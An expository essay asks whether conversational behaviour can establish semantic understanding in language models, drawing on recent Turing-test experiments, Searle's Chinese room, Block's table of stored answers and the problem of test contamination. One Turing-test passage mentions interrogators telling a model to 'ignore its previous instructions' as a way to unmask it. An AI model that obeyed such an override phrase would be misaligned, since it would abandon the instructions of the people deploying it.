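# Whether behavioural evidence can establish semantic understanding in language models

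## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and people who converse with the better ones now often take them for human. The question of whether such a conversation can show that a program understands what its words mean predates language models. People still debate it in the form that the British mathematician Alan Turing gave it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to investigate, because answering it from the ordinary use of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll, so he replaced it with a game.

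In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. In most later, simpler versions, a human and a machine both claim to be human, and the interrogator decides which one is. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

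Turing was concerned with understanding as well as imitation. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had objected that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet from thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that examiners already use a version of the game, the oral examination, to find out whether a candidate "really understands something or has 'learnt it parrot fashion'". In his imagined example, the examiner asks a sonnet-writing machine why it chose "a summer's day" over "a spring day". The machine answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner points out that "a winter's day" would, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Because each question builds on the last answer, it is hard to pass with a prepared speech.

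Seventy-odd years later, Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, reported that machines had passed. They recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 paid participants online. Each interrogator typed to a person and a machine at the same time, and after five minutes chose the one they believed to be human. Over 1,023 games, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of the games it played and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 56%. They chose ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine, in 23%.

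Those high figures depended on a prompt that told the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With little more than an instruction to convince the interrogator, plus some background information, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and Llama to 38%. (Even 36% would have satisfied Turing's forecast, which needed the interrogator to be wrong only three times in ten.)

The three-party design matters because it makes the interrogator compare two witnesses. In an earlier two-party version, the interrogator met one witness and judged whether it was human. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports that people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real humans 67% of the time. Interrogators who trust everybody inflate both numbers, which can't happen when they must choose between two witnesses.

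Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran a fifteen-minute version of the three-party test, with 205 online participants and 396 games. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5, won 59% of its games, Llama won 56% and ELIZA won 17%. The replication addresses the concern about time, but the same two researchers ran it, so it remains open whether another laboratory would get the same result.

The interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, which is quite different from Turing's oral examination. One of the more reliable grounds for a correct verdict was that a witness didn't know something, so a machine could lose by knowing too much. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the study, Bergen said that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". The experiment recorded people's guesses about who was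 human. It didn't ask them to judge whether a witness understood anything, so inferring understanding from their guesses needs an argument.

### How a language model is made and used

Language models are trained on a fill-in-the-blank test, repeated on an enormous scale, in which the blank is usually the next word. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, traces the test to the educational psychologist Wilson Taylor, who in 1953 had students guess a missing word from its surroundings, and illustrates it with a line of Shakespeare missing its last word: "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou". A model starts as a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, set more or less at random. It assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, to each word or fragment of a word). The training procedure compares these probabilities with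 the word that actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more likely. The target is always another piece of text, and nothing in the procedure refers to actual mirrors or faces.

After this stage, a model continues documents. To make a chatbot, developers train it further on examples of dialogue, and often on feedback. People, or other models standing in for them, compare answers, and training shifts the parameters towards the kind of answer they prefer. Developers also reward the model for succeeding at tasks whose results a program can check, such as doing a sum or writing a piece of code. Many models now write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A model's *training history* consists of the texts, feedback and tasks that shaped its parameters, together with how the texts came to be written.

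A model can also act, with help. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes the effects and adapts. A language-model agent consists of the model and a "harness", the ordinary software around it. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a few lines of code. The harness runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model uses that result to write the next command. This loop can repeat many times without human intervention. The model still outputs only text, but some of that text now causes actions. A system has *environment engagement* if it reads the state of something other than a user's messages, acts on it and observes the results.

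Agents leave two kinds of record. The *transcript* contains the model's inputs and outputs, including any written reasoning that the developers keep. The *tool log*, which the harness keeps, contains the commands the agent issued and what the tools returned. If an agent writes that it has deleted a file, that sentence is in the transcript, and the tool log shows whether a delete command ran.

Both records count as *behavioural evidence*, which is whatever an observer can see of a system from outside: its outputs, its actions, and how both change with its inputs. Training history and the numbers inside the model are not behavioural evidence in this sense, though there may be good reason to appeal to them.

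### Three claims about meaning

People who say that a chatbot "understands" may mean quite different things. The mildest claim is that its output has meaning for readers, which hardly anyone disputes. A cook, for example, can follow a recipe that a model wrote. But a passenger can also follow a printed bus timetable, and no one thinks the timetable understands anything. It has *derived meaning*, which comes entirely from the people who made it and the people who read it.

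A stronger claim is that the model itself refers to things. *Reference* is the relation between a word and the thing it stands for, such as the relation between "Paris" and the city. When a model produces a sentence containing "Paris", readers will think of the city, but that does not show that the model has said something about the city, as a Parisian would have.

*Semantic understanding* is a grasp of what words and sentences mean, as opposed to skill in producing the right strings. Understanding and reference can each occur without the other. Someone who overhears the word "boson" and asks what a boson is has asked about bosons without understanding the word. A historian of chemistry understands "phlogiston", though no such substance ever existed.

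Researchers don't always distinguish these claims. Søgaard says that "having semantics" can mean producing words with content, having internal states with content, or understanding words with content, and for his purposes he assumes that producing and understanding language use the same capacities. That is a large assumption, because a sceptic will readily grant that a model produces meaningful text without granting that it understands language.

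The debate also relies on a distinction between two parts of meaning. *Inferential semantics* concerns relations between expressions. For example, a speaker can know from the words alone that anyone who buys a car has bought a vehicle. *Referential semantics* concerns relations between expressions and the world, such as the relation between "car" and the cars parked in the street. Søgaard calls referential semantics weak when words correspond to some *representation* of the world, such as a set of images, and strong when they connect with the world itself.

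### What "establish" can mean

On one very strong view, answering every question that an examiner can think of *entails* understanding, meaning that no possible system could do so and fail to understand. A single coherent counterexample would refute this view, even if nobody could build the system it describes. This is why philosophers give so much weight to imaginary machines, especially John Searle's Chinese room.

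Or one might hold only that the behaviour *supports* the claim of understanding to some degree. Here the arithmetic of evidence helps. Write U for "the system understands" and E for the behaviour that someone observed. Then

odds of U after seeing E = odds of U before × P(E given U) / P(E given not-U).

The fraction at the end measures the strength of the evidence. In an invented example, 90% of candidates who understand a subject pass an oral examination, and so do 10% of those who don't. The fraction is then 9, and a pass turns even odds that a candidate understands the subject into nine to one. If the questions leaked beforehand, so that 80% of the candidates without understanding also passed, the fraction would drop to 1.125. A pass would then be almost no evidence of understanding, even if a candidate's answers were the same word for word, because those answers would be easier to give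 without understanding.

Something like a leak may have occurred in the Turing test. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experience were among the least effective ways to tell the machine from the person. They suggest this is because the models' training text is full of descriptions of experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Interrogators who typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions guessed correctly more often, but they rarely tried these methods, and those who did may have been more skilled anyway. These results concern telling humans from machines, but the lesson also applies to understanding, because the strength of an answer as evidence depends on how else the system could have produced it.

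Much of the dispute over behavioural tests comes from confusing evidence that entails understanding with evidence that only supports it. In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) reads Turing as holding that passing the imitation game is sufficient for thinking. He rejects that view and argues that behaviour is indispensable but can't establish claims about reasoning or understanding on its own. His reading of Turing is open to doubt. Turing called the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and he defended his test by appeal to the "polite convention that everyone thinks", which sounds more like a rule about when to stop doubting than a proof.

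Konigsberg makes a stronger case about the background knowledge that supports the convention. When a person reports pain, the listener already knows that the speaker has a nervous system and a body that can be hurt, and learned the word in childhood by being hurt. Most of this background is missing for a machine, so the same words can be weaker evidence from a machine than from a person. The argument doesn't show how much weaker, and "insufficient" could describe evidence anywhere from nearly conclusive to nearly worthless.

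What makes words meaningful is also distinct from what lets an observer know that they are. A banknote is genuine because a central bank issued it, but a shopkeeper checks the watermark. A good enough forgery passes that check, while a genuine note that has been through the wash may be impossible to verify. Similarly, if reference depends on a word's history, a conversation might be fluent without it, or might fail to reveal it where it exists. Hilary Putnam and Donald Davidson each made a point of this kind using the example of a machine that can only converse. Evidence that an observer cannot tell whether words have meaning is not, by itself, evidence that they have none.

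### Six positions on language models

Søgaard sorts the debate with four yes-or-no questions. Does a language model have inferential semantics? Does its internal structure give it referential semantics? Do outside causes, such as its training data and developers, give it referential semantics? Or do outside causes give referential semantics only to chatbots, through human feedback? The answers can in principle combine in sixteen ways. He found defenders for five of these combinations and then added his own.

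| Position | Inferential semantics | Referential semantics |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No semantics | No | No |
| 2. Inferential only | Yes | No |
| 3. Internal structure | Yes | Yes, because relations among the model's internal representations match relations among things |
| 4. Communicative chains | Yes | Yes, because the model inherits words from people who used them to refer |
| 5. Human feedback | Yes | Only in chatbots, which have learned from people's responses |
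| 6. Søgaard's own | Yes | Yes, through internal structure and outside causes together |

On the internal side, Søgaard claims evidence only for the weak kind of reference. He also allows that different words may get their reference from different sources, colour terms mainly from internal structure and proper names mainly from the chain of speakers who passed them on.

The table sets out what would make a model's words meaningful, and each entry calls for different evidence. Conversation bears most directly on the inferential account, because speakers draw inferences in words. A researcher testing position 3 would want to examine the model's internal representations. Positions 4 and 5 depend on where the words came from and who responded to them during training, which a transcript of a conversation may not show.

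## Searle's Chinese room and the program that passes every language test

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. Suppose a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned and storms out without paying. Because people know how restaurants work, they will say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never says so. Schank's programs could give such answers because they stored a "script", a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that a machine running such a program literally understood the story.

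The American philosopher John Searle thought the program understood nothing. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he proposed to test the claim that it understood by imagining that his own mind worked the way the program did. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself alone in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing. Someone hands in a second batch, with English rules for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules identify each symbol by its shape, so he can follow them without knowing what any symbol means. A third batch arrives with further rules, which tell him what shapes to hand back in response to the shapes he receives. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the shapes he hands back "answers" and the English rules "the program".

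The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any native speaker would. In time the programmers become so good at writing rules, and he at following them, that nobody outside can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. But he understands the English questions, while the Chinese ones are squiggles to him. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

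The idea of a person carrying out a program by hand is older than Searle's argument. David Cole's *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces it to a "paper machine" for playing chess that Turing described in 1948, whose operator needn't know that the symbols are chess moves. In a Soviet short story of 1961, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese. Searle's version has the advantage that the same person works in both English and Chinese, so he can compare understanding a language with not understanding one.

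### The premise that carries the weight

Searle argued against a view he named "strong AI", which holds that a computer with the right program literally understands, and that the program explains how people understand. He rejected the claim that something could understand *solely* because it runs the right program. He had no objection to using computers as tools for studying the mind, and he agreed that machines can think, since brains are machines and they think. He even accepted that a digital computer could think, because at some level of description a brain runs any number of programs.

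Ten years later, Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the argument as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics.
4. Therefore programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds.

A program is formal in that its rules apply to symbols by their shape, regardless of what the symbols stand for. The same program can therefore run on very different hardware (Searle suggests old beer cans strung together with wires and powered by windmills). The premise about minds is that thoughts are *about* things, a property philosophers call intentionality. Few people would reject either premise, so the argument depends mostly on the premise about syntax and semantics, which the Chinese room is meant to support.

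Searle's premise applies to every program, so even one that copied the human method exactly would not understand. He explicitly distinguishes this claim from the point that two machines can give the same answers by different methods, which Ned Block illustrates with an imaginary machine that looks up its replies in a table.

Searle has a second argument for the premise. Suppose the man in the room reads the Chinese symbols as chess moves, while a woman watching through the window reads them as predictions about the stock market. Searle says that because the symbols can be read in all these ways, they have no meaning of their own. The argument is more convincing for referential semantics than for inferential semantics. A new reading changes what a symbol stands for, but not the pattern of which strings lead to which others, and grasping that "car" implies "vehicle" might consist largely in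 having such a pattern. Searle would presumably reply that a pattern among marks isn't an inference until the marks mean something.

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied in the same issue of *Scientific American* with *Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990). They agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but objected that his syntax premise carries "90 percent of the weight" of a conclusion almost identical to it. Researchers in classical AI were betting that the right manipulation of symbols would produce understanding, so Searle assumed they were wrong by taking the premise for granted. The Churchlands said the premise may be true, but Searle is in no position to know that.

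Churchland and Churchland illustrated this with a parallel argument about light. In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. In the Churchlands' example, a critic waves a magnet about in a dark room. By Maxwell's theory this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the critic concludes that electric and magnetic forces can't be sufficient for light. The critic is wrong, because the magnet moves about 10<sup>15</sup> times too slowly to produce visible waves. Looking into the dark room could not have settled what light is. That took research, and the Churchlands think the same is true of meaning.

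Searle gave two answers. The first was that the syntax premise is a "simple logical truth", as he put it in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, so there is nothing for research to find out. The second was that the cases of light and symbols are not alike. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects, so physicists could explain light in terms of them, but a formal symbol has no causal power except to bring about the next step of the program. The computer's hardware does have other causal powers, but anyone who appeals to those has abandoned strong AI, according to which the hardware doesn't matter.

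The first answer seems too quick, because the premise can mean two things. One is that a symbol's shape doesn't carry its meaning, which is true by definition and which nobody denies. The argument depends on the much stronger claim that no *running process* that operates on shapes could ever amount to understanding, and a definition can't establish that. The philosopher David Chalmers parodies the argument in an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats: recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, cakes are crumbly, and so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake.

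A running program, like baking, is a series of physical causes and effects. A defender of strong AI can therefore say that understanding comes from the causal organisation shared by all machines running the program, whatever they are made of. That may be false, but Searle needs an argument against it, and his only other argument is the Chinese room thought experiment.

### Could something else in the room understand?

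The most common objection, which Searle first heard at Berkeley, is the systems reply. It accepts that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but holds that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system does understand. Searle answers by having the man memorise everything and do all the work in his head, without the room. The whole system is then inside him, and Searle argues that he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

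Some of Searle's opponents then said that the man contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He adds that one can also describe a stomach as processing information and running a program, so if having an input, an output and a program in between were enough for understanding, stomachs would understand things too.

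Memorising the rules helps Searle's argument less than it appears to, because even with the whole system inside him, the man can't necessarily do everything that some part of him can do. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that parts of a person's brain may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though the person couldn't solve them. Cole adds that if someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't describe Searle's height or breakfast. So if running the program creates any understanding of Chinese, it belongs to someone other than the man, and his ignorance isn't evidence against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the virtual mind reply.

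These objections weaken the inference from "the man doesn't understand" to "nothing here understands". But the only positive reason they give to believe there is a second mind is the quality of the Chinese answers, and the two sides disagree about whether good answers show understanding. Searle complains that the systems reply begs the question, and he has a point, but his own argument does the same if he simply assumes that only the man could understand.

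### Contact with the world

Searle heard the robot reply at Yale. Its proponents suggested putting the computer inside a robot, with a television camera for eyes and with arms and legs that the program controls. The robot could then see hamburgers and pick them up, and its words would be connected with the things they are about.

Searle first observes that this reply "tacitly concedes" that understanding isn't solely a matter of manipulating symbols, because it adds causal relations with the outside world. Anyone who accepts this has given up strong AI as Searle defined it, and must also say that a program that only converses lacks something understanding requires, however well it converses.

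Searle then repeats the thought experiment with himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this, so the camera's input is just more meaningless symbols to him.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted Searle's claim that running the same program as a brain isn't enough for having beliefs. He thought the right causal connections with the world would be enough, although no one yet knew what they were. In his view, Searle had shown that one kind of connection doesn't work, the kind that passes through a little man shuffling symbols in a robot's head, and had wrongly inferred that no kind would. The philosopher Tim Crane suggested that if Searle memorised the rules and then went about among Chinese people, he would soon work out what the symbols mean. That seems right, but he would be using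 human learning abilities, and the question was what the program could do.

In answering the robot reply, Searle assumes that the robot's words can be about hamburgers only if something inside the robot *knows* what they are connected with. Semantic externalists, who hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, needn't accept that. A person can see even though the cells in their visual system don't know that they are connected to an eye. If the causal connection is enough to give the robot's words their reference, it doesn't matter that the man inside has never heard of the camera. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle resisted externalism and continued to tie meaning to consciousness. The disagreement is therefore about what meaning is, and changing the thought experiment won't resolve it.

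The robot reply also changes what an observer should look for. Someone who only reads the robot's side of a conversation can't tell whether "hamburger" is connected with hamburgers. Someone who watches the robot fetch one when asked has seen evidence that the transcript doesn't contain. (Language-model agents are a present-day form of the robot reply.)

### Simulated brains

In the brain-simulator reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley and M.I.T., a program reproduces every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain as she understands a story. Its proponents argue that if the machine running the program doesn't understand the story, it is hard to see how she could. Searle finds this an odd argument from believers in strong AI, since the view's appeal was that it could explain the mind without studying the brain. He then replaces the rule book with water pipes. The man opens and closes valves,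 each connection between pipes stands for a synapse in the speaker's brain, and the right answers come out at the far end. Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding, just as, in a comparison he made later, a simulated stomach won't digest a pizza.

In the original room, Searle could report from the inside that he understood nothing. He can't report what it is like to be a set of water pipes, so here he relies on the reader's sense that plumbing doesn't understand. But a visitor walking around inside an enlarged brain wouldn't find anything that looked like understanding either. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz made the same point about a thinking machine the size of a mill. The comparison with digestion may also mislead, because a program that simulates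 a person adding two numbers does produce the sum, whereas a simulated stomach produces no digested pizza. Searle would say that the output is a sum only for the people who read it, which takes the argument back to the syntax premise.

The most awkward case for Searle is one in which surgeons replace a patient's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that, on Searle's view, the patient would probably go on speaking as before but eventually stop meaning anything by it. Searle could accept that result. He allows that something other than a biological brain might think if it has causal powers equivalent to the brain's. But he doesn't say which powers those are, so no one can check whether the chips have them.

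### From programs to tests

The other-minds reply, also from Yale, is the one that directly concerns behavioural evidence. According to this reply, behaviour is people's only evidence that others understand Chinese, so if a computer passes the same tests, they must, to be consistent, say that it understands too. Searle answers briefly that the problem is what he is attributing to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he *knows* that they have them. He argues that what he is attributing can't be just a program and its output, because those can exist without the mental state.

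This is a fair defence of a thesis about programs, but it also means that the thesis isn't about evidence. A conclusion about language tests needs a further argument: the room passes every language test, nothing in the room understands Chinese, and therefore passing every language test doesn't guarantee understanding. The systems reply challenges the second premise, because "nothing in the room understands" is a stronger claim than "the man doesn't understand". If Searle is nevertheless right about that premise, the room refutes the view that passing such tests *entails* understanding.

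Passing the tests can still be good evidence of understanding. In the notation used earlier, the room shows that P(E given not-U), the chance of the behaviour without understanding, is above zero. A thought experiment can't establish how far above zero it is, because that depends on how often systems without understanding pass the tests.

Searle treats behaviour as evidence of a mind, but he thinks that knowing how a system works can cancel that evidence. He discusses this in response to what he calls the combination reply, which imagines a robot whose computer simulates a human brain and whose behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. Searle says it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to believe that this robot has a mind, "as long as we knew nothing more about it". He adds that people attribute mental states to dogs and apes for similar reasons, because the animals' behaviour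 makes no sense otherwise and because they have eyes, noses and skin like ours. But he would stop attributing a mind to the robot if he learned that its behaviour resulted from a formal program.

We know that language models run programs, so by this reasoning their behaviour would not be evidence of understanding. But running a program can't be enough to defeat the evidence, because Searle says that brains run programs too. He must mean that the program fully explains the robot's behaviour, so there is no need to assume a mind. Yet a complete account of a person's neurons might explain what the person says just as fully, and no one would conclude that the person doesn't understand. Searle would answer that neurons cause understanding and formal operations don't, but this relies on the syntax premise again. Anyone who doubts that premise can still treat a model's behaviour as evidence, while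 asking whether the model has some easier way of producing the same answers.

A model's statements about itself are little help in deciding whether it understands language. In a 2024 exchange in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ChatGPT first said that it understood English words. When the questioner brought up Searle's argument, it agreed that the argument applied to systems like itself and said that it lacked genuine comprehension. Both answers are easy to find in the kind of text such models learn from.

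### Trained networks

In 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese room as close to science fiction because no program could come near passing the Turing test. This objection is much weaker now that models have passed in Jones and Bergen's experiments. But these models, unlike Schank's programs, were not given a handwritten script about restaurants, and whatever they have in its place came from training.

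Churchland and Churchland argued in 1990 that neural networks escape Searle's argument. Such a network transforms one pattern of numbers into another through many weighted connections. It may learn to manipulate symbols by rules, but that isn't its basic way of working. Searle responded with a "Chinese gym", a hall full of men who speak only English and carry out the operations of the network's nodes and connections. No one in the gym understands Chinese. Since a serial machine can carry out any computation that a parallel one can, a single man with a rule book could do the work of the whole gym.

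The Churchlands replied that no neuron in a person's brain understands English either. They also calculated that simulating a human brain with people would take at least 10<sup>14</sup> of them, more than the population of 10,000 Earths. If anyone did build such a system, they thought, we should assume by default that it thinks.

Searle is right that the two kinds of machine are equivalent, and this extends to language models. In principle, a person with a printed copy of the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models that Jones and Bergen tested, could work out its next word with a pencil. Each word requires roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of the 405 billion parameters, so at one operation a second it would take about 25,000 years. Doing this arithmetic wouldn't teach the person any Chinese. So it makes no difference to the formal argument whether training or a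 programmer produced the rules. Still, the example of the magnet in the dark room is a reason to be wary of intuitions about a process slowed down this much.

In a more recent preprint, *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, Chang-Eop Kim of Gachon University in South Korea argues that the room persuades people because they picture someone turning the pages of a rule book, and that this picture relies on two assumptions about how AI works. One is that a designer wrote the rules in advance, for symbols related to one another only as the rules state. The other is that the system has no access to what it is processing, just as the man can't tell whether a question is about emotions or geography. Kim thinks both assumptions were reasonably accurate in 1980 but neither fits a modern network.

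Kim challenges the first assumption by citing a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. During training, the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which decompose a signal into waves, although the method was in neither its training data nor its design. Kim also cites studies in which models' internal representations match the structure of what their training data describe.

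The evidence against the second assumption is more mixed. According to Kim, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, altered a model's internal activity to plant a concept and checked whether the model reported it. The most capable model did so about 20% of the time under the best conditions, well above the rate for random alterations of similar size. Song and colleagues tested 21 openly available models and found no sign that the models had privileged knowledge of their own word probabilities. Kim points out that the two studies measured different things and that nobody has yet independently replicated Lindsey's.

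Kim claims that Searle's old intuition now needs a new defence, and that "does it understand?" should be replaced by separate questions about how well a system's internal states reflect the world, how much access it has to them, and whether it has any experience. On this scheme, the Chinese room scores close to zero on the first two, although the man inside is conscious. Language models do better on both, and whether they have experience remains open. Kim doesn't claim to have refuted Searle or to have shown that language models understand. A system can track the structure of the world without grasping it, as a thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat.

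Kim's argument works better against the picture of the room than against Searle's premises. Searle allowed the man "any formal program you like", so the rule book could contain a trained network's parameters. If the man carried out Lindsey's experiment by hand, he would change some numbers as instructed and produce a Chinese sentence naming the planted concept, with no idea that he had reported anything. It also seems wrong to score the room near zero for how well it reflects the world. The rule book would have to encode a great deal about how mountains and rivers are related for the man to answer every question about them as a native speaker would.

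But a richer rule book is a problem for Searle too. He dismissed the Chinese subsystem because, he said, it knows only which squiggle follows which. That may be a fair description of a program that matches questions with stored answers, but it is much less convincing for one that has to work its answers out.

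## Block's table of stored answers and the tests meant to rule it out

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case of a program that matches questions with stored answers, a machine that stores an answer to everything. People can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is enormous but finite. In Block's story, a team of programmers lists every conversation in which the second speaker makes sense throughout. They write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, to give that speaker a consistent personality.

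When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that open with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the interrogator types again, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines so far and prints the fourth line from one of them. It would give sensible answers for the full hour, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". The programmers thought of its answers in advance, including any good puns.

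Block was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, rather than being clever. The usual objections to defining mental states by behaviour don't refute this definition. An actor can pretend perfectly to be in pain, so pain behaviour isn't enough for pain, but it is hard to see how something with no intelligence could pretend perfectly to be intelligent. The table of stored answers shows how this is possible, and the example works equally well for understanding, because looking up a string of letters doesn't require knowing what it means.

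Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produced it. He doesn't think the processing has to resemble a human's. If Martians traded, made films and wrote for academic journals as people do, but their minds worked quite differently, he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. He claims only that at least one way of producing the right answers doesn't count as intelligent, and unlike Searle with the Chinese room, he doesn't object to programs as such.

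Block's chess example shows that learning how a performance was produced can change what it is evidence of. Jones plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once. Then someone notices that he is copying each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board. The moves are just as good as before, but they are no longer evidence that Jones is good at chess.

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that Block's machine has no intelligence, but in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) he blames its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings. He compares the machine to a suitor reciting love poetry that someone else whispers to him, since it gives only the answers its programmers supplied. This would let a behaviourist reject the machine without looking inside. But the conversation doesn't reveal where the answers came from. Block also considers a table that came into existence by cosmic accident,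 without programmers. Nobody supplied that machine's answers, yet it seems no more intelligent than the original.

### The size of the table

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and fragments of words), and a conversation lasts for 1,000 tokens, which is a few minutes' talk. The number of possible strings is

50,000<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 10<sup>4,699</sup>.

The observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. The table would be too large to store even though most of the strings are gibberish and the machine needs only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If the interrogator types half of the 1,000 tokens and has only two sensible choices for each, the table must still cover 2<sup>500</sup>, or about 10<sup>150</sup>, interrogations.

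Block gives a similar estimate, 10<sup>1,500</sup> strings for an hour's conversation, and replies that the size makes no difference. He is attacking a definition of intelligence, and a machine need only be logically possible to refute it. Daniel Dennett suggested saving the definition by requiring the system to avoid a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Block answers that this requirement concerns what happens inside the system, so anyone who adds it has already accepted his conclusion.

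The table therefore refutes the view that sensible answers *entail* understanding, but it gives no reason to doubt that a particular language model understands. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, can't fit a table of all possible conversations into its 405 billion parameters. A serious doubt about whether it understands has to involve a mechanism that would fit into those parameters.

Block suggests that a machine that only had to do as well as most people might combine a fairly small set of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. ELIZA looked for key words, so it could answer "My father is afraid of everybody" with "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" A sceptic can similarly suggest that language models combine memorised training text with learned shortcuts.

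### Memorisation, shortcuts and the value of a pass

A model has partly memorised a test if it can reproduce some of the answers, or something close to them, because of its training. This happens easily because people copy and discuss popular tests online, and the copies end up in the training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, cite evidence that GPT-4 did much worse on programming-contest problems that were missing from its training data. They add that software that looks for copied text can miss a simple paraphrase.

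A shortcut is a rule for getting the right answer without engaging with the question. On a badly designed multiple-choice test, for instance, the longest option might usually be correct. A model can learn to use a clue like this without anyone intending it, and will do well until someone removes the clue.

It is often hard to tell whether a model is reasoning or reproducing patterns from its training data. Michal Kosinski gave GPT-3 stories from developmental psychology in which a character has a false belief, and it did about as well as nine-year-old children. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories, which still required reasoning about a false belief, and the models did much worse. The original success could have come from memorised stories or from some pattern in how such stories usually go. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues,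 2026) discusses the same difficulty in tests of moral judgement, where it is called the "facsimile problem". Still, Millière and Buckner argue that memorisation can't account for everything these models do, so the doubt has to be about particular results.

A shortcut can make a pass almost worthless as evidence of understanding, just as leaked questions can in an exam. In this example, again with invented numbers, a system either understands the sentences in a test or relies on a shortcut. On ordinary sentences, it passes 95% of the time if it understands them and 90% of the time if it uses the shortcut. A pass then multiplies the odds of understanding by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which barely changes them.

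The examiners now rewrite the sentences so that the shortcut leads to the wrong answer. The new sentences are slightly harder, so a system that understands passes 90% of the time, while one that uses the shortcut passes 5% of the time. A pass now multiplies the odds that the system understands, rather than uses the shortcut, by 18. Its answers may look no more impressive than before, but a pass is strong evidence because the shortcut would probably have failed.

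There is usually more than one rival to worry about. Suppose that if the system doesn't understand, there is a 75% chance that it uses the shortcut and a 25% chance that it has memorised the rewritten sentences too, in which case it passes 85% of the time. Then

P(pass given not-U) = 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.25,

and a pass multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.25, or 3.6. Catching the shortcut more reliably would hardly help. Even if it never passed, the figure would rise only to about 4.2, because the memorising system would still get through.

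### Pronouns that grammar doesn't settle

Pronouns seemed a promising basis for a test without shortcuts. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the word "it" refers to the trophy. Replacing "big" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a reader has to know something about putting things into containers to tell which object is meant. The computer scientist Terry Winograd used a pair of this kind in the early 1970s. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge, as an alternative to the Turing test.

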